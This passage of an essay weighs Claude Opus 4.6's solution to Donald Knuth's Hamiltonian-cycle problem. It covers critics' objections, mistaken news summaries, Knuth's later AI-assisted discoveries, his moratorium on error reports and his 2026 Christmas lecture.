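Few people know more about combinatorial algorithms than Knuth, and he had worked on the problem for several weeks. But he doesn't say how many hours he spent on it or what he tried, and he was writing a book at the time. Failure by one expert over a few weeks shows that the answer wasn't obvious, but not much more.

As far as anyone knows, Knuth's question was new, but some reports made it sound much older. logdew's *Claude Opus 4.6 Solved a 30-Year Problem* (2026) makes this error in its title and describes a chapter left unfinished for decades. Guninski (2026), in *[OT] AI Claude solves open problem unsolved by Knuth*, passed on a news report that Claude had "independently" solved a "long-standing" conjecture. Knuth does call it "my conjecture", but he had held it for only weeks.

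One could also object that Claude only had to find one of the 760 valid rules. Blind guessing would still have been hopeless, since only about one in 10¹⁸ of all possible rules of this form is correct. But anyone who already suspected the right form could have found a valid rule with a routine search.

Knuth says Claude found its rule "by deducing where to look". This is a little generous, because Claude noticed the pattern in an old search result after most of an hour of failed attempts. Still, Claude did notice it, and Knuth doesn't mention having thought of looking for rules of this kind before he saw one.

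The AI-assisted solutions that other people found within days also suggest that the problem was less difficult than it might have seemed. They had the advantage of knowing that Claude had succeeded, but the problem was evidently within reach of several models in March 2026. This makes it less likely that Claude was merely lucky.

### How much of the work was Claude's

In *Notes on Knuth's Hamiltonian Cycles Paper*, a programmer argued that 31 explorations under manual supervision are "not autonomous research". That is correct, but a person can keep a session going without supplying ideas, and the ideas in this one seem to have been Claude's.

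The same programmer thought Claude was good at directed search and pattern matching but could not yet build new abstractions. The session gives mixed evidence on this. Using layers was a real change of viewpoint, though a fairly natural one, and Claude found no comparable idea for the even sizes.

Many of Claude's other ingredients were familiar too. The three-dimensional serpentine was a known Gray code, and Cayley digraphs, the algebraic family in which Claude placed the problem, are standard objects in group theory. Castelvecchi (2026) found in a May *Nature* feature, *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, that AI systems were still mostly reusing techniques from the existing literature. Claude's rule fits that description fairly well, though the rule itself seems to have been new, and much human research also applies known techniques to new questions.

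A more serious limit on what the episode shows is that the task came with a perfect test. To check a rule at m = 11, a program follows three routes of 1331 steps each and confirms that none closes early, which takes a fraction of a second. Claude could therefore reject bad ideas within minutes without needing a person to judge them. Many research questions have no such test. For example, no short program can decide whether a new definition is useful or whether a long written argument has a gap.

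Schneier (2026), in *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, makes a similar point about the AI-derived counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. The counterexample was hard to find but quick to check.

However, a good test doesn't fully explain the success. The test could eliminate wrong rules, but Claude still had to come up with a right one. Its large annealing experiments produced no general rule, even though the same test was available.

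Michael Orlitzky made the most pointed criticism in the thread Guninski started on the developer mailing list for SageMath, an open-source mathematics system. He asked how much the monthly subscription to Donald Knuth costs, and added that everyone on the list had probably used a computer to discover things that are probably true.

This is a fair description of the result before Knuth proved it, but in an ordinary computer experiment the mathematician decides what to compute, and here Claude made most of those decisions. The missing proof is also weak evidence about what models could do. Knuth worded the problem as a request for a decomposition, not a proof, and he mentions no attempt by Claude to write one. GPT-5.4 Pro proved the much messier even-size construction a few days later.

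### Knuth as a witness

Knuth examined this result more closely than most people who comment on AI examine the results they discuss. He proved the rule, counted all the rules of its kind and compared several of them. He had also shown little interest in promoting AI. After experimenting with ChatGPT in 2023, he decided to leave such research to others.

However, Knuth did not run the session himself. A pseudonymous programmer, ayushnix (2026), made this point to people who argued that if AI was good enough for Knuth, it was good enough for them. ayushnix replied that Knuth's friends had used the models and had to steer them repeatedly, so the argument was an appeal to authority. This is right as a reply to that argument, since Knuth reported a result that impressed him and did not recommend that anyone adopt a tool. ayushnix also wondered whether Knuth had written the proof himself, but Knuth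 calls it "my proof" in the postscript about Lean.

Knuth learned about the session secondhand, which matters more for the history than for the mathematics. Anyone can run the program, but his account of how Claude arrived at it depends on what Stappers told him and on a log that Claude kept of its own work and often neglected to update. Such a log can omit false starts or make the reasoning look tidier than it was, though this one does record many failures, which is somewhat reassuring.

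Knuth's earlier published test involved a model from early 2023, so part of his surprise may reflect three years of progress that he had not followed closely. Someone who used the newest models every day might have been less surprised by the same result.

The note also gives no success rate. Knuth's drafts contain many unsolved questions, and he doesn't say how many of them anyone had given to a model without success. The only recorded failure is on the even sizes, half of the same problem. A reader can conclude from one success and one failure that Claude Opus 4.6 could sometimes supply the main idea for a modest open problem, but not how often.

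### Reactions in March

Much of the public comment came from programmers and bloggers. Knuth mentions two mathematicians, Buzzard and Morrison, in his note because of the Lean check, but he doesn't quote either of them on Claude's abilities. On the SageMath list, Guninski joked that AI would own everyone, and Kwankyu Lee agreed with Knuth that these were interesting times.

On 3 March the programmer Simon Willison posted the opening paragraph of Knuth's note on his blog without comment (Willison, 2026), which was probably typical of how the note spread. In that paragraph Knuth expresses shock and joy at what he calls a dramatic advance, but he doesn't mention the restarts, the need for a proof or the failure on even sizes until pages later.

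Several summaries contain mistakes about the mathematics or about Knuth's judgement of it:

- logdew listed the general solution for "even dimensions" as still open. The digraph in Knuth's problem always has three dimensions, and the open cases were even sizes.
- cusy's *Don Knuth names his latest work after Claude.ai* gives the number of valid rules correctly but has Knuth finding none of the 760 more beautiful than Claude's. Knuth had looked at only several of them, and he soon heard about a simpler one.
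- Osinga, in *The world this wiki*, had a language model summarise a year of *The Economist*. The resulting entry compares the problem to finding a travelling salesman's shortest route, although no distances are involved, and it takes "odd" to mean that an odd number of routes remained at each stop. The mistake may have arisen in the summary and not in the magazine.

The errors about the problem's age and Claude's independence all exaggerate the achievement. Knuth's note was freely available and only five or six pages long, but evidently more people heard about his endorsement than read the note.

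### Knuth's experience after the note

Knuth announced the note on his *Recent News* page under the heading "'AI' greatly surprised me for the first time". He still puts "AI" in quotation marks there, but he has kept adding examples of useful work done with it.

One of them, from March, concerns a much older problem than the one in the note. In 1974 the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra described self-stabilising systems, networks of processors that come to work correctly from any starting condition even though each processor sees only part of the network. In a 1985 seminar, Knuth and his first-year graduate students tried to make Dijkstra's methods work with fewer states, but did not succeed. It was the toughest of about fifty problems he tackled with students in that seminar over the years.

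Aquino-Michaels has found exact solutions for up to six processors and improved the known upper and lower bounds for up to ten, but the general problem is still unsolved. Knuth credits a combination of language models working as research agents, modern constraint solvers, Lean's mathematical library and far more computing power than existed in 1985. His description doesn't show how much of the progress came from the language models.

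In May Knuth reported three more surprises. GPT-5.4, coached by Stappers and Tomas Rokicki, had found improvements to *Signed Skeletons*, an informal note Knuth wrote in 2020 in memory of the mathematician John Conway. Rokicki also improved Knuth's interactive polyhedron viewer and told him that GPT-5.4 had helped a lot.

An undated entry on the same page describes a more embarrassing discovery. Around 2001 Knuth put a program called SPIDERS online as an instructive example of how to generate certain combinatorial patterns. More than twenty years later, Soojin Nam found a serious bug in it with Claude's help, and also told Knuth how to fix it.

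These examples partly answer the objection that Knuth was judging from a single success, because they come from different people, two companies' models and several kinds of work. But they are all successes that people chose to send him, and in each case someone other than Knuth worked with the model.

### The moratorium on error reports

By autumn, the same ability to find mistakes had become a burden to Knuth, who had welcomed error reports from his readers for more than fifty years. In *Moratorium*, Knuth (2026) announced that he would not look at reports submitted after 25 November until he had posted an updated list of known errors for the book concerned. With the help of language models, readers were sending reports faster than he could read them, and he insists on checking each one himself.

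Matias (2026) blamed the decision on "LLM slop" and wrote that Knuth had ended his programme of responding to errors. But Knuth calls the policy temporary, and his complaint is about volume and duplication. From a random sample he concluded that the vast majority of recent reports repeated issues that other readers had already submitted. Repeated reports can still be correct, and Knuth gives no figure for false ones, so his announcement can't show how accurate the models were. It also gives no reason to think the models' reports were mostly rubbish.

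Knuth's news page still carries an older plea for readers to check his most technical exercises, because nobody had reported errors in some of them and he suspected that nobody had read them carefully enough. Readers can now have a language model read such exercises, and hundreds of them can report the same mistake on the same day. Knuth, who is 88, still has to verify the corrections alone.

### The December lecture

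Knuth chose "Claude and *The Art of Computer Programming*" as the subject of his annual Christmas lecture at Stanford on 3 December. According to the abstract on Stanford University's *Donald Knuth's Annual Christmas Lecture 2026* (2026), tools that were "unreliable a year ago" are "becoming amazingly helpful". Knuth planned to describe his experience of using them while writing new parts of the book and revising old ones. This was a change from March, when he had considered himself poorly qualified to tell stories about language models.

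The recording went private after the livestream, so details of the lecture are hard to check. In *Donald Knuth, Near The End*, hiblick (2026) wrote about it as a viewer who enjoys these lectures mainly for the jokes. Faisal (2026), in *Donald Knuth Says Claude Solved a Problem That Stumped Him for Weeks*, gives a fuller account of what Knuth said about AI.

According to Faisal, Knuth began receiving large numbers of error reports around May. One email listed 17 errors, a later one 91, and another more than 200. On some days he received as many as 300 reports, and he spent November trying unsuccessfully to keep up. He also told the audience that an AI agent had found a deeper error in one of his proofs and suggested the correction, and that he only wished people had found the mistakes earlier. Some reports also answered questions he had left for future research.

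In Faisal's account, Knuth rebuked Wolfram in 2022 over a program written by GPT, but their published exchange about ChatGPT dates from April and May 2023. The story may be garbled, or it may concern another exchange. The account's figures for error reports are more plausible because they agree with Knuth's own explanation of the moratorium.

### Comparison with the Riemann hypothesis

By the time of the lecture, AI had produced results far beyond the one in Knuth's note. In November, Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, and that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. He also quoted the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's astonished reaction to that autumn's wave of AI proofs. The Riemann hypothesis was already known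 to be hard because generations of mathematicians had tried to prove it, and Lean could check the proof. For Claude's graph rule, the best evidence of difficulty is still Knuth's statement that he had spent several weeks on the problem. But the rule fits in six lines, and a patient reader can follow one of its cycles by hand.
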